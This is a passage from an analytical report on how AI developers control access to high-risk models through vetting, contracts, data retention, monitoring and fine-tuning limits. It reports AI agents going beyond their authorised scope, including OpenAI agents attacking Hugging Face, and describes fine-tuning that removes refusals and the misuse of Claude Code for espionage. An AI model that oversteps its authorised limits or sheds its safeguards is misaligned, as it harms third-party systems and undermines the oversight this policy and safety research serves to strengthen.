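The October list is shorter than the one for Fable 5 and omits malware development and evading security software, so approved red teams may be able to do some work that Anthropic prohibits on Fable 5. But the October list only gives examples, so customers can't assume Anthropic permits everything missing from it.

What the public can do without approval also changes. Anthropic blocks Fable 5 from finding flaws that other widely available models would miss, so a blocked request can become acceptable once competitors' models can find the same flaws. In September it began letting the public use Fable 5.1 to find software flaws, but not to develop exploits for them. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* gives this as one reason the new cyber safeguards produced 60% fewer false positives. Part of the reduction therefore came from allowing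 more kinds of requests, not from a more accurate classifier.

### Trusted access in biology

Anthropic launched Fable 5 with a very broad biology classifier because, according to Anthropic, developing a narrower one first would have delayed the model by weeks or months. In August it rewrote the classifier's rules to allow more harmless questions. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that biology questions then went to the fallback model about 85% less often. The change mainly helped people with everyday questions, such as what a lab result means. Fable still blocked professional biology and drug development, and most researchers in those fields had to use Anthropic's Opus models.

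Anthropic is opening Mythos to some of these researchers through a separate programme it developed with the US government. By late August it had enrolled the first participants, and in September it expected to let other scientists apply soon. Anthropic had already exempted some users from the classifiers' restrictions under ASL-3, an earlier set of stricter protections.

OpenAI has several similar arrangements. Its *Life Science Research Special Access Program* gives selected institutions more detailed answers on dual-use subjects but still blocks help with weapons. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* invites organisations to apply to use OpenAI's general models for work such as vaccine development, public health and biosafety. The Decoder reports that OpenAI launched a specialised model, GPT-Rosalind, only for qualified business customers in the United States. OpenAI later extended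 access to US government and allied teams that work on public health or defence against biological threats.

A developer may find it harder to judge a customer's purpose in biology than in cybersecurity. A penetration tester can show permission from the owner of a named system, but a virus has no owner whose permission would be enough to justify studying it. A university can confirm that a scientist works there and that it approved the project, but it can't guarantee that nobody will misuse the results, which might help both vaccine developers and weapon makers.

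*Know Your Scientist* (Feldman, Feldman and Anton, 2026) argues that content filters work poorly for AI tools that design proteins. Nobody can yet reliably predict what a new protein will do, so a new threat may not resemble anything on a list of known dangers. The paper proposes a three-tier system of verification and monitoring, in which research institutions vouch for their own scientists.

OpenAI's programme for general models already relies on institutions in a similar way. The research must fit the institution's mission, and a named person must oversee access and watch for insider threats. The institution must tell OpenAI within 24 hours if it suspects unauthorised access or misuse. These conditions help against a rogue employee but are much less useful if the institution itself supports dangerous work.

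Tom's Guide's *Anthropic says it blocked researchers using Claude for possible bioweapon research* describes Anthropic's investigations of requests that reached Claude through a platform serving many life scientists, including virologists with ties to civilian and military institutions. The researchers tried to hide the purpose of their work, and individual requests could look legitimate. Checking the platform's identity would not have shown Anthropic which scientist was making a request, and the scientists' affiliations would not have shown its purpose. The findings are Anthropic's own, and Business Standard's *Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab* reports that they met some scepticism.

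### When the model exceeds its assignment

Verification makes it less likely that a customer will misuse a model, but it can't prevent the model from doing something an honest customer never asked for. OpenAI warns that running a model with reduced safeguards adds to both risks. Suppose a customer asks a model to test one server, and the model finds a password that also opens a neighbouring server the customer has no permission to test. A general model might refuse to use the password there, but a permissive model's training makes that refusal less likely.

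OpenAI's own AI agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out multi-step tasks, went beyond their assignment when they attacked Hugging Face. OpenAI says GPT-5.6-Cyber was not involved, but that model also sometimes went outside the approved scope in OpenAI's later tests.

OpenAI advises Daybreak customers to run security work in a sandbox with no access to sensitive production systems or the open internet, and to test regularly that the sandbox still blocks that access. It also advises them to specify which systems and actions they have authorised, and to enforce those limits through the model's permissions. For riskier work, it recommends additional monitoring and human oversight.

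It also strongly encourages Codex users to replace full access with "auto-review". Auto-review checks actions that need elevated permissions before the model carries them out, and can block those with a significant risk of destructive behaviour. Customers can adapt the review rules to their own work.

Goller welcomed the advice on sandboxes and limited permissions, but pointed out that enforcement "lives in your infrastructure, not in the model". Customers therefore have to do much of the work of containing a model with relaxed safeguards. They can't always isolate it completely, because some authorised tests target production systems. In those tests, customers have to rely more on narrow permissions and on someone reviewing the model's actions before they take effect.

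## Contracts on use and how they are enforced

Sandboxes and narrow permissions help customers who want to stay within their authority, but they don't stop a customer who deliberately uses a model to attack someone else's server. Suppose two approved testers ask a model to attack the same server, and only one has the owner's permission. Both have passed the identity check and a classifier would score their requests the same, but the tester without permission has broken a contract with the developer.

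The contract defines which uses the developer has authorised and makes the customer responsible for staying within them. If the customer goes outside them, the developer can close the account without proving a crime, and in a serious case it can sue. Restricted models come with terms beyond the usual terms of service and usage policy. Some clauses limit fine-tuning and the training of competing models.

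### What Daybreak customers agree to

Everyone in Daybreak must accept OpenAI's Cyber Abuse Policy. The policy forbids compromising the "integrity, confidentiality, or availability of an information system". That covers tampering with data, reading it without permission and making a system unusable. The policy also forbids dual-use work by anyone who has malicious intent, lacks proper authorisation or exceeds their authorisation.

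Honest customers could break the rule on exceeding authorisation by accident. For example, a testing firm's work would exceed its authorisation if its AI agent strayed onto a neighbouring server. OpenAI makes customers responsible for keeping their use within the approved scope. It would presumably treat an accident more leniently than an attack, but it doesn't promise this in the Daybreak terms.

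Customers may work only on systems they own, operate or have explicit permission to test. Professional testers normally get this permission in a signed document that lists the systems, the dates and the methods allowed. OpenAI doesn't routinely collect these documents, so the clause matters most after something has gone wrong, when OpenAI can ask the customer to show the permission.

Daybreak is also for internal use only. A customer may not resell access, pass other people's requests through its account or build Daybreak into a product. It must use the account and project that OpenAI approved. Without these rules, OpenAI would vet one company, and that company would decide who else got access. OpenAI directs companies that want to serve outside clients to a separate partner programme. A purchase or commercial agreement doesn't guarantee access.

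Anthropic has a similar default but describes the exceptions in more detail. Each service or product that a company offers to its own customers needs separate approval:

| What the company offers | What its customers may do | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| Managed service | Receive finished work that the company's staff have reviewed | Accepts applications |
| Constrained product | Use a defensive tool, but not direct the model or see its raw output | Accepts applications for Defense Access, with data retention |
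| Any other product | For example, prompt the model themselves | Doesn't yet accept applications |

A company officer must sign off on the arrangement, and serving customers without approval is grounds for removal from the programme. A penetration-testing firm with Red Team Access therefore needs a second approval before using that access for clients, even though such firms mostly work for clients. This is inconvenient, but it lets Anthropic examine who will receive the results. Independent bug hunting counts as internal use, although the systems belong to someone else, because the researcher isn't working for a client.

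### Countries and owners

OpenAI and Anthropic also limit where customers may use their models. Both publish lists of supported countries that leave out China. But a company based in an unsupported country can get around such a list by opening a subsidiary in a supported one.

In September 2025, Anthropic barred companies controlled from unsupported regions, wherever they operate. This includes any company more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by firms headquartered in those regions. Anthropic argued that governments such as China's can compel companies to share data or cooperate with intelligence services, and that subsidiaries could use its models to help their parent companies build competing ones. An Anthropic executive told the Financial Times that the rule would cost the company revenue in the low hundreds of millions of dollars.

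The willingness to lose that much suggests the rule was more than a gesture. The rule is still crude, because a company's ownership doesn't reveal what it does with a model. A Chinese-owned firm in Singapore that makes accounting software loses access along with one that supplies the military. The rule also depends on knowing who the owners are, which is easy for a listed company and much harder for a private one with several layers of holding companies.

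### From a stored conversation to a lawsuit

A clause has little effect if the developer never learns that a customer has broken it. For example, to notice that an employee of an approved testing firm is attacking a company that never hired the firm, the developer usually needs a record of what the employee asked for.

By default, OpenAI stores monitoring logs of API use for up to 30 days, or longer if the law requires it or OpenAI needs them to protect its services or other people from harm. The logs can contain requests, answers and classifier results. Anthropic's *Covered Models* sets a minimum retention period of 30 days for its most capable models, which include every version of Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Automated systems then search the stored conversations for signs of misuse.

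If automated checks find possible misuse, a person may investigate. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* explains that staff can't read conversations with these models by default. A small group of approved reviewers can open them through a controlled process, for example after an automated flag, and the system records each access in a log that the reviewers can't alter.

The investigator has to work out whether the firm ordered the attack, the employee is acting alone, or a thief is using the employee's login. Anthropic says some of the misuse it has seen involved credentials stolen from business customers. Closing the whole account would stop a thief but also cut off the firm, which in that case is a victim.

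The developer can therefore start with a milder measure. OpenAI may block, slow or reroute requests, and its software may tell the user that it has temporarily limited their access. Anthropic reserves the right to narrow or withdraw a customer's access to its verification programme, "in our sole discretion", if it sees activity that breaks its policies. In the example, the developer could suspend the employee's access and ask the firm for proof of its client's permission. If the firm couldn't produce any, or had known about the attack, the developer could close the account.

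US law requires developers to report apparent child sexual abuse material, so OpenAI keeps images flagged as such for manual review even when the customer has zero data retention. The data terms of OpenAI and Anthropic mention no comparable duty to report hacking. In a case like the example, the developer would largely decide for itself whether to call the police or warn the target.

A lawsuit is usually the last resort. It is slow and public, and the developer eventually has to identify a defendant. But it can achieve things that closing an account can't, such as a court order to seize a website.

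### The espionage campaign of 2025

Anthropic noticed suspicious activity on its service in mid-September 2025. It investigated for about ten days, closing accounts as it identified them, notifying affected organisations and working with the authorities. On 13 November it disclosed that a group had used Claude Code for espionage against about 30 organisations, including technology companies, banks, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic said with high confidence that the Chinese state sponsored the group.

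The attackers broke into a few of these organisations before Anthropic stopped them. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80–90% of the work, with people stepping in at a small number of important decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting login details that didn't work. Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no technical evidence that other organisations could use to check the account or search their own systems.

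If Anthropic identified the group correctly, its members had no right to use Claude and also broke the ban on hacking. The contract did not keep them out, but it gave Anthropic clear grounds for closing the accounts once monitoring had detected the misuse. Anthropic announced no lawsuit, and suing would have achieved little, since a state intelligence service is unlikely to appear in a US court over a breach of terms of service.

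### Microsoft's lawsuit over stolen access

In late July 2024, Microsoft discovered that someone was using API keys stolen from its customers to get into its Azure OpenAI Service, which sells access to OpenAI's models. A group that Microsoft calls Storm-2139 had built tools that used the stolen access and supplied them to other people, some of whom paid. By the time Microsoft noticed, users were already producing images that its rules prohibit, including fake sexual images of celebrities made without their consent.

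Microsoft revoked the group's access and sued ten unidentified people in a federal court in Virginia in December 2024. The court let Microsoft seize a website central to the operation. Microsoft reported that group members then began guessing which of them it had identified, and that some wrote to its lawyers to blame others. In February 2025 it named four defendants, who lived in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. It had also identified two people in the United States but didn't name them, to avoid interfering with possible criminal investigations.

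The lawsuit disrupted the group and exposed some of its members, which blocking the stolen keys alone would not have done. But Microsoft relied largely on laws against computer intrusion, circumvention of copyright protections and racketeering. The customers whose keys were stolen held the contracts for that access, and they hadn't knowingly done anything wrong. The case is therefore better evidence for the value of monitoring and those laws than for that of usage terms.

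### Why developers want to keep conversations

Many business customers don't want a developer to keep their conversations. Before June 2026, eligible customers could get zero data retention even for the strongest models that Anthropic and OpenAI offered them. When Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, it made 30 days of retention mandatory for both. Forrester's *How Fable 5 And Mythos 5 Change AI Security, Data Retention* points out that this overrode customers' existing zero-retention agreements. Customers could keep those agreements only for other Claude models.

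Anthropic's main reason for storing conversations was that some attacks become visible only across many requests. Stored conversations can also reveal a stolen login, because the thief's requests differ from the customer's usual ones.

The customers' objections, which Anthropic describes in *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, were also serious. Law firms handle privileged documents, and banks hold information that could move markets. Strict rules often limit who may see such material, so an Anthropic reviewer may not be allowed to look at it even for a good reason. A company that lets a new supplier store sensitive data may also have to notify all its own customers and rewrite its contracts with them. Anthropic promised not to train on the data, but this did not address the objections to storing and reviewing it.

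Anthropic had expected the reaction, predicting that the policy would "be unpopular with customers who have come to expect zero retention" (Metz, *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI*). It added that the policy could hurt its business, especially if competitors didn't follow.

Unlike Anthropic, OpenAI promised in August to keep offering zero data retention for its most advanced models, according to Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). The July edition of Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* allowed no exception for customers who had zero data retention, but in September Anthropic offered eligible customers a temporary exception for Fable 5 and Fable 5.1, which it later extended to Fable 5.2. The exception covers only customers' own internal business applications, and Anthropic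 can change or withdraw it.

Engadget's *Anthropic softens its data retention policy for Mythos and Fable model use* notes that Anthropic had also declined to impose the retention rule on its latest Opus model. Limiting retention to the most dangerous models makes sense, because a missed attack would do the most damage there. But the sequence of events suggests that a developer struggles to keep a strict safety term when its main competitor advertises a looser one.

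### Monitoring data the developer can't read

Both companies have since built systems that look for patterns across conversations while the customer holds the data. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) describes its version, Private Safety Processing. Conversations from customers with zero data retention stay in storage that the customer controls, and automated systems can compare related conversations there. If the systems find signs of misuse, OpenAI learns only the type of activity and how severe it appears to be. The customer gets the full alert and can share the conversations with OpenAI to appeal a penalty or help with an investigation.

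Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards work similarly. According to Metz, the customer stores 30 days of conversations with its own cloud provider and holds the encryption keys. The cloud provider runs Anthropic's software, which occasionally scans the conversations for about 15 minutes. The customer receives an alert with the relevant details. Anthropic also receives an alert but cannot see the conversations. Anthropic doesn't charge for the system, but the customer pays for the storage. Anthropic's zero-retention offer is meant to last until customers can move to this system.

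The main arrangements differ in where the conversations are and how much the developer can learn from them:

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | What the developer's staff can learn |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, default for the API | With OpenAI, usually up to 30 days | What the monitoring logs contain |
| OpenAI, zero data retention with Private Safety Processing | In storage the customer controls | Type and severity of an alert |
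| OpenAI, Private Retention | With OpenAI, encrypted | No conversations, unless the law requires review |
| OpenAI, Safety Retention | Flagged content with OpenAI | Flagged content |
| Anthropic, default for its strongest models | With Anthropic or a cloud provider, at least 30 days | Flagged content, through logged access |
| Anthropic, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards | In the customer's cloud account, 30 days | That an alert occurred |

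OpenAI's promise of zero data retention is less firm than its August announcement suggests. OpenAI reserves the right to make a model ineligible for zero data retention for particular customers if it notifies them in writing beforehand. It can then move those customers to Private Retention. It can instead choose Safety Retention, which allows people to review flagged content, if it considers this reasonably necessary to investigate or prevent severe risks. Zero data retention also doesn't cover some parts of OpenAI's API, including fine-tuning jobs and large batches of requests.

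Daybreak approval doesn't include zero data retention, and customers who use GPT-6 Cyber with zero data retention must set up Private Safety Processing. Anthropic requires retention from everyone in its Cyber Verification Program unless they have an exemption, which covers only internal use. Both companies therefore monitor security customers more closely than their general privacy promises might imply. This is reasonable because approval has already loosened the other safeguards for these customers.

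There has been little time to see how well either new system works. *OpenAI тестирует ИИ с защитой корпоративных запросов прямо во время обработки* (2026) dates the start of OpenAI's rollout to September. Pogorelec (2026), in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data*, reports that Anthropic's system entered public beta in late November. Neither company's announcement includes figures on how many attacks its system catches or how often it raises a false alarm.

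### Who holds the evidence

Sanchit Vir Gogia of the consultancy Greyhound Research describes the original disagreement in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026). Anthropic wanted enough material to investigate a case itself, while OpenAI wanted the customer to keep the case material and the developer to keep only the alert. Gogia considers OpenAI's design workable but hard to verify, and points out that it moves the work of investigating to the customer without reducing it.

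This suits a large bank. When an employee or someone using a stolen login triggers an alert, the bank wants to find the culprit. It has staff trained to do so and answers to a regulator. It may well investigate better than the developer could, because it knows what its employees are supposed to be doing.

The arrangement works much less well if the customer is the attacker. The alert then goes to the people who caused it, and they also control the evidence. The developer can suspend the customer based on the alert alone, but most alerts may be false because misuse is rare. The developer must either risk cutting off an honest company or trust a customer it has reason to suspect. Eligibility rules reduce this danger by keeping unknown customers out, so the privacy of the system depends partly on how good the initial checks are.

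Anthropic justified retention partly by the need to connect activity across accounts, but its announcement doesn't explain how software scanning one customer's storage would connect a conversation there with one in another customer's storage. Anthropic could compare alerts if both accounts triggered them, but it would miss activity that looks suspicious only when the two conversations are read together.

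OpenAI is also testing a more private option called Private Inference, which would hide a customer's conversations from OpenAI even while the model is processing them. It uses isolated hardware whose protections outsiders can verify. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, announced the first closed test on 25 November. Private Inference would remove much of the remaining reason to distrust OpenAI with confidential data, but it would also make OpenAI depend still more on automated monitoring and on customers' own investigations. This privacy is hard to reconcile completely with OpenAI's action plan for cybersecurity, which lists "preserving visibility and control in deployment" as one of its five pillars.

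### Access through another company's cloud

Many businesses buy OpenAI's or Anthropic's models through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. The cloud company then often has the customer's account, payment details and stored conversations, while the developer has the expertise to recognise misuse of its model. An investigator may therefore need help from both.

Anthropic's retention rule for its strongest models applies on every cloud, but on Amazon Bedrock and Google's Agent Platform the data stays with the cloud provider. Anthropic normally requires human review of automated safety flags for its Cyber Verification Program, but Bedrock doesn't yet support this. Until Enterprise Frontier Safeguards are available there, Bedrock customers can join the programme only if they already have an exemption from retention. On Google's platform, customers in the programme must accept an additional safety agreement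 and turn on data sharing with Anthropic for each model and location they use.

Customers who use Daybreak through Bedrock still need OpenAI's approval, but that requirement does not settle who monitors them afterwards. In the Storm-2139 case, the stolen keys belonged to Microsoft's customers, and Microsoft found the misuse and went to court.

Cloud companies may also set different limits. When OpenAI tightened its block on API traffic from China in July 2024, Microsoft said its own offering of OpenAI's models to eligible customers there had not changed. A customer excluded by one company's terms may therefore be able to get a similar model from another.

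When a platform is built on a model, the developer may know the platform but not its users. Anthropic ran into this problem when it investigated life scientists who reached Claude through such a platform. A contract can require the platform to check its users and report abuse, and OpenAI makes customers with zero data retention responsible for their users' compliance. The developer still depends on the platform to carry out these duties.

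### Whom a contract can reach

Contracts work best on customers with something to lose. A security company that misuses Daybreak could lose its access, clients and reputation, and a court could order it to pay damages. A person who opened an account with a stolen identity risks little more than that account.

This makes contracts a reasonable basis for giving known organisations more access, but weak protection against criminals and hostile states. The espionage group ignored Anthropic's terms, and Storm-2139 gained access under other people's contracts. Contracts are also harder to enforce across borders. A US court can order an American hosting company to hand over a website, but a judgment against someone in Iran is very difficult to collect. Criminal cases are similarly limited when the suspect's government won't cooperate.

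Contracts also give victims of misuse little direct help. If a customer uses a model to break into a hospital, the hospital usually can't sue under the customer's agreement with the developer, because it isn't a party to it. The hospital may have other legal claims, but the developer decides whether to enforce the usage policy, and it might prefer to avoid publicity by quietly closing the account.

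The developer also writes the terms and can change many of them without the customer's consent, as both companies' rules on retention show. Developers need some of this freedom because they can't foresee every kind of misuse when a customer signs. But it means a business can build its work around a model and then lose the right to use it on the terms it agreed to.

Customers have some influence over the terms. More than 100 of them, including major banks, helped Anthropic design Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, and the company changed a rule that it had defended on safety grounds. These customers had leverage because they were large and Anthropic wanted to keep them. A volunteer maintainer or a two-person testing firm that dislikes a new term can generally only accept it or stop using the model.

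## Limits on fine-tuning

Usage policies limit what customers do with a model, but developers need separate limits on fine-tuning because it changes the model itself. A company may only want a model to sort insurance claims or write in its house style, but training on the company's examples adjusts the same weights that produce the model's refusals. Stanford HAI (2024), an AI institute at Stanford University, reports that fine-tuning can weaken refusals across many kinds of harmful request, sometimes even when the training data is harmless and the customer doesn't intend to weaken them.

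A customer who weakens a model by accident may never notice. The model does its new job well, and honest users seldom ask for anything it should refuse. Whether anyone else can notice depends on who trains the model and where:

| Who trains the model | Who can inspect the training data | Who can test the result |
|---|---|---|
| A customer, on the developer's or a cloud company's servers | The customer and the host | The customer and the host |
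| The developer, for approved users | The developer | The developer, and users through their requests |
| Anyone, on a downloaded copy | Only the person training it | Only that person, unless they share the model |

OpenAI trained the permissive model GPT-5.6-Cyber itself. Hosted fine-tuning by customers needs more safeguards than training by the developer, because the customer chooses the data.

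### Which models customers can still fine-tune

The simplest control on hosted fine-tuning is to limit which models customers can train and who may train them. By late 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic seemed to have stopped letting general customers fine-tune any of their current models.

In August, OpenAI's *Model optimization* listed models for fine-tuning from the GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 families, along with the reasoning model o4-mini, but none from GPT-5 onwards. OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service. In May it shut out organisations that had never fine-tuned a model, and in July those that hadn't used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days. OpenAI's *Deprecations* listed an October shutdown date for fine-tuned versions of o4-mini and GPT-4.1 nano.

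The remaining customers can start new training jobs until 6 January 2027. On 14 January OpenAI will retire GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 along with their fine-tuned versions, so a version of either trained on 6 January would normally be usable for about a week.

Anthropic offered Claude 3 Haiku, the smallest Claude model of its generation, for fine-tuning through Amazon Bedrock. AWS's *Fine-tuning for Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku in Amazon Bedrock* (2024) described Bedrock as the only fully managed service for fine-tuning Claude. In July 2026, AWS's *Customize a model with fine-tuning in Amazon Bedrock* still listed Claude 3 Haiku but no other Claude model, and only in Amazon's Oregon region. AWS's *Claude 3 Haiku* gives 10 September as the model's end-of-life date on Bedrock, after which customers will apparently have no Claude model to fine-tune.

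Google was more permissive in 2025, when it let cloud customers fine-tune Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its strongest model. Other cloud companies mostly offer older or open-weight models for fine-tuning. In a Microsoft blog post, *Announcing extended support for Fine Tuning gpt-4o and gpt-4o-mini*, davevoutila (2026) promised existing customers more time to train both models. AWS's *Amazon SageMaker AI now supports serverless reinforcement fine-tuning for 12 additional models* (2026) lists gpt-oss-120b, which OpenAI released with open weights in August 2025.

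| Service | Models customers can fine-tune | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-4.1 mini | Active existing customers, until 6 January 2027 |
| Anthropic's models on Bedrock | Apparently none | Nobody |
| Microsoft Foundry | GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, among others | Existing customers, for these two |
| Amazon Bedrock (July list) | Amazon's Nova and Titan models, Llama 3.1 to 3.3 | Bedrock customers |
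| Amazon SageMaker AI | Open-weight models, including gpt-oss, Qwen, DeepSeek and Llama | SageMaker customers |

OpenAI's notices don't give safety as a reason for closing its fine-tuning service. In *OpenAI is winding down the fine-tuning API and platform*, a discussion on its developer forum, one customer asked whether they had "wasted money and compute" on a model that would disappear. The closure keeps customers from altering OpenAI's most dangerous models. But a business that still needs fine-tuning will probably turn to an open-weight model, which it can later move to a server where nobody monitors it.

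### Data, purposes and ownership

Eligible customers also have to accept contract terms. Under the May 2025 version of OpenAI's Services Agreement, customers guarantee that they have all the necessary rights to the material they submit. OpenAI normally protects API customers financially against claims that an answer infringes someone's intellectual property. Under its *Service terms*, updated in November 2026, this protection doesn't apply if the customer had no right to use the fine-tuning files that helped produce the answer.

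OpenAI's usage policies apply to fine-tuned models too. Customers generally may not use answers from OpenAI's models to develop competing models, but an exception lets them "fine tune or customize models" through OpenAI's own service. A customer can therefore train GPT-4.1 mini on answers from GPT-4.1.

In return, OpenAI limits its own use of the data. A reseller's copy of OpenAI's agreement permits fine-tuning on customer content "solely for the benefit and use of Customer". According to ConductAtlas, which tracks changes to companies' terms, OpenAI keeps the training files until the customer deletes them and doesn't share the resulting model with other customers. Keeping the files may help an investigator find out why a model began to misbehave.

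Under the May 2025 agreement, the customer owns the model's answers but "obtains only a limited right to use the Services". ConductAtlas found the same wording in the version dated January 2026. The May 2025 agreement has no separate clause on who owns a fine-tuned model. A customer can build one into a product but can't resell access to the account. It can transfer the agreement only to a company that takes over substantially all its business or assets, so a start-up could sell its fine-tuned model only as part of a sale of the whole company.

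Thinking Machines, an AI company that offers fine-tuning as a service, gives customers much more control. Its *Service Terms of Use* let them download the models they have trained "for use within your own environment". Customers must ensure that their data is lawful and doesn't infringe anyone's rights. If the original model is open-weight, allowing the download adds little risk, because the customer could have trained a copy elsewhere. Allowing customers to download a closed model would mean giving up most of the controls that hosting provides.

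### Checks on the data and the finished model

The host can screen the customer's examples before training starts. A 2025 edition of Microsoft's documentation for Azure OpenAI describes an automatic check for categories such as hate, self-harm and violence. If the check finds harmful content above a set severity level, the job fails. Microsoft tells the customer which categories caused the failure and doesn't charge for the job.

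Screening training data can block legitimate projects. For example, a company that wants a model to recognise threatening messages needs to train it on threatening messages. Fine-tuning on harmless examples can also accidentally weaken a model's refusals, and screening can miss this, so the host needs to test the fine-tuned model as well.

OpenAI's *Supervised fine-tuning* describes tests in 13 categories, including hate, sexual content, violence and advice on illegal acts. Each category has a preset pass threshold. If too many answers in a category fail, OpenAI blocks the model from deployment and tells the customer which category it failed, so the customer can correct the data and try again. Microsoft also tests models between training and deployment.

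These tests are sensible for a customer-service model based on GPT-4.1, but they would be too weak for a model rated High or Critical. None of OpenAI's 13 categories is specifically about cyberattacks or biological weapons, although the one for illegal acts could cover some of both. OpenAI's guide also doesn't give the pass thresholds or the number of models that fail, so outsiders can't judge how strict the tests are.

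The host can still run classifiers on a fine-tuned model's requests and answers. Fine-tuning doesn't alter a separate classifier, so the classifier can catch harmful answers to requests that the model no longer refuses. This is the main safety advantage of hosted fine-tuning. The advantage may not fully extend to classifiers that read a model's internal activity, such as Anthropic's probes. Fine-tuning changes that activity, so a developer would need to check that a probe trained on the original model still works on the fine-tuned one.

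The last control is to withdraw access. OpenAI can suspend a customer who breaks the agreement, which also cuts off the customer's fine-tuned model. It can also retire a model with less than its usual six months' notice if safety requires it. Honest customers lose their fine-tuning work whenever OpenAI retires the original model, even if nobody has misused it.

### Licences on downloaded models

A developer has no such controls over a downloaded model, so it relies on the licence. Meta's Llama licence lets people modify the weights and own their changes, but Meta owns the original. Anyone who shares a modified version must include the licence, display "Built with Llama" and begin the new model's name with "Llama". They must also follow Meta's acceptable use policy, which forbids uses such as developing weapons or malware. Recent versions of the policy also forbid deliberately removing safety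 measures.

Responsible AI Licences (RAIL) focus on harmful uses. BigScience, an international research project, released its language model BLOOM under one in 2022, and Stability AI used a similar one for Stable Diffusion. Both licences allow modification but list prohibited uses. Anyone who shares a modified version must include the same restrictions as an enforceable part of its licence. The restrictions also cover models trained on the original's output to imitate it.

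| | OpenAI's hosted terms | Llama licence | RAIL for BLOOM and Stable Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | Customer must have the rights to it | No separate rule | No separate rule |
| Purposes | Usage policies; no competing models | Acceptable use policy | List of prohibited uses |
| Ownership | Right to use the service | Modifier owns the changes | Modifier can claim copyright in the changes |
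| Passing the model on | Only with the business | Allowed, with the licence and a "Llama" name | Allowed, with the same use restrictions |

These conditions are meant to follow the model from one user to the next, but they can easily get lost. Someone who modifies a model and uploads it without the licence has broken the terms, but people who download the new version may never see those terms. The law is also unsettled on whether copyright protects model weights. If it doesn't, the developer has to rely on contract law, and a contract may not bind someone who never agreed to it.

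Enforcement appears to be weak. Meta's licence requires the name of a model made from Llama to begin with "Llama". The Chinese company DeepSeek called one such model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-70B, publicly breaking this simple rule unless Meta agreed to an exception. AWS now offers that model for fine-tuning.

More serious breaches are harder to stop. In November 2024 Reuters reported that researchers linked to China's army had built a military chatbot from a Llama model. Meta said its policy didn't permit this, but the company could not switch off their copy. After its first LLaMA model leaked in 2023, Meta used takedown notices to remove it from websites, but people who had already downloaded the weights still had them. Like the terms for hosted models, licences work best on established companies.

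### OpenAI's worst-case tests of gpt-oss

OpenAI released gpt-oss under the Apache 2.0 licence, which places almost no limits on modified versions, so before the release it tried to find out how dangerous the model could become if someone fine-tuned it for harm. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) explains that developers usually test only the version they plan to publish. On one set of questions about biological threats, that version of gpt-oss scored zero because it refused to answer. The score did not show what the model would know once someone removed its refusals.

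OpenAI's researchers simulated a skilled attacker who could spend millions of dollars on computing but could not build a similar model from scratch. They fine-tuned one version of the larger gpt-oss model to stop refusing requests, and others to be as capable as possible in biology or cybersecurity. The first version refused almost no unsafe requests and kept its general abilities. OpenAI did not publish any of these versions.

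The researchers compared them with OpenAI's closed model o3, which the company had rated below High in both fields. They also compared the biology results with those of three Chinese open-weight models, DeepSeek R1, Kimi K2 and Qwen 3 Thinking, to see whether gpt-oss would give attackers anything new.

| Tests | Fine-tuned gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open-weight models |
|---|---|---|
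| Biology, OpenAI's four tests | One point better on one, worse on three | Generally the best, often by little |
| Biology, tests by the non-profit SecureBio | Similar on average | About 3–5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Cybersecurity | Equal or worse | Not compared |

Fine-tuning helped more in biology than in cybersecurity, largely because it removed refusals and improved the model's use of web search. The original model had never refused the cybersecurity test questions. It failed mostly for general reasons, such as managing its time badly or giving up on promising approaches. In a simulated network, neither o3 nor any version of gpt-oss completed an attack without hints.

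OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the model had not reached High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that publishing it might add slightly to the biological abilities already available in open-weight models. They had not fine-tuned the rival models in the same way, so they probably overstated how much gpt-oss would add.

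This was a much better test than checking whether the published model refuses, and fairly good evidence of what an attacker could do in August 2025. It is weaker evidence about later attackers, who can use the same weights with better data and tools. Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that their training sets were small and their tools simple, and that further training on biology texts might have achieved more.

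Using existing open-weight models as the benchmark for deciding what to release also has a weakness: if each developer publishes a model only slightly more dangerous than the last, the total increase can become large without any one release looking reckless. Wallace and colleagues raise this problem themselves and recommend also considering the absolute level of danger. By that standard, OpenAI could not easily justify publishing the weights of Astra, which it rates Critical even before any harmful fine-tuning.

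### Safeguards meant to survive fine-tuning

Wallace and colleagues expected that safe open releases would eventually need ways to stop people from training a model for certain tasks. Researchers have tried two main approaches: making refusals harder to remove and keeping dangerous knowledge out of the model.

Tamirisa and colleagues (2024) took the first approach in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. During training, they repeatedly simulated an attacker's fine-tuning and adjusted the model so that it would still perform badly on dangerous tasks afterwards. They reported that the safeguard survived hundreds of steps of hostile fine-tuning. Later that year, Qi and colleagues tested this method and a similar one in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. They found that small changes to the attack could defeat the protection, and warned that durability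 tests can easily make a safeguard look more durable than it is.

Removing knowledge from a finished model has also proved difficult. The Google DeepMind paper *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) states that removing a dangerous ability entirely "has so far remained elusive technically" and might damage too many useful abilities. It recommends restricting dangerous models to vetted users and purposes. This restriction works only while the developer keeps the weights private.

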